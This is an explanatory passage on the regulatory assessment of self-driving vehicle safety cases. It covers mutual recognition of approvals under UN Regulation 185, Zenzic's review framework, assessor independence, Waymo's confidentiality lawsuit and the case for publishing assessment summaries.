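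Under UN Regulation 185, an authority that lacks expertise may have to accept the judgement of one that has it, or appears to have it. Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements would also apply to an authority that receives another country's approval, and Britain's representative replied that they apply only to the authority granting it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Accepting another country's approval saves small countries from repeating a difficult assessment, but it also means that one careless assessment could admit a vehicle to many countries.

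In Britain, Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021) shows people reviewing trials of self-driving vehicles what evidence to look for. It divides the safety case into operation, the system itself and security, and accepts different formats because no single one has proved superior. The guide also scales the review to the trial, so a test on a closed track with a safety driver needs far less scrutiny than a remotely supervised vehicle on a public road. It is not intended for commercial deployment, where there is no safety driver to make up for a gap in the argument.

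An assessor's independence depends partly on who pays for the assessment. Manufacturers in Europe can choose which national authority to apply to, and they pay for the assessment, so authorities and testing companies have some reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult. After the diesel emissions scandal, the EU gave the Commission powers to test vehicles itself and fine manufacturers. The periodic audits of the safety management system, for example every two years, can be internal as long as they are independent. An internal auditor knows the company well but also works for it. Using an outside assessor does not guarantee independence either, as QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod affair showed.

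Confidentiality keeps most other people from checking. In January 2022, Waymo sued California's Department of Motor Vehicles to stop it from releasing parts of the company's permit application, and a court sided with Waymo the next month. The Los Angeles Times reported that the material covered how Waymo would handle emergencies and what it would do if a car drove where it was not supposed to. That information might have been useful to the fire department as well as to competitors.

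Regulators appear not to have published a full assessment of any driverless vehicle's safety case. The detailed public reviews, such as Haddon-Cave's report on the Nimrod and the two investigations Cruise commissioned, came after failures. A regulator can publish more without giving away a product's design. For the medical software IDx-DR, for example, the FDA released a summary of its reasons and the main results. In a study of 900 patients at ten clinics, the software correctly identified 87% of patients who had more than mild disease and 90% of those who did not. A vehicle regulator could publish the ODD, the main claims, the results against each threshold and the assessor's unresolved doubts, while keeping source code and security details secret.
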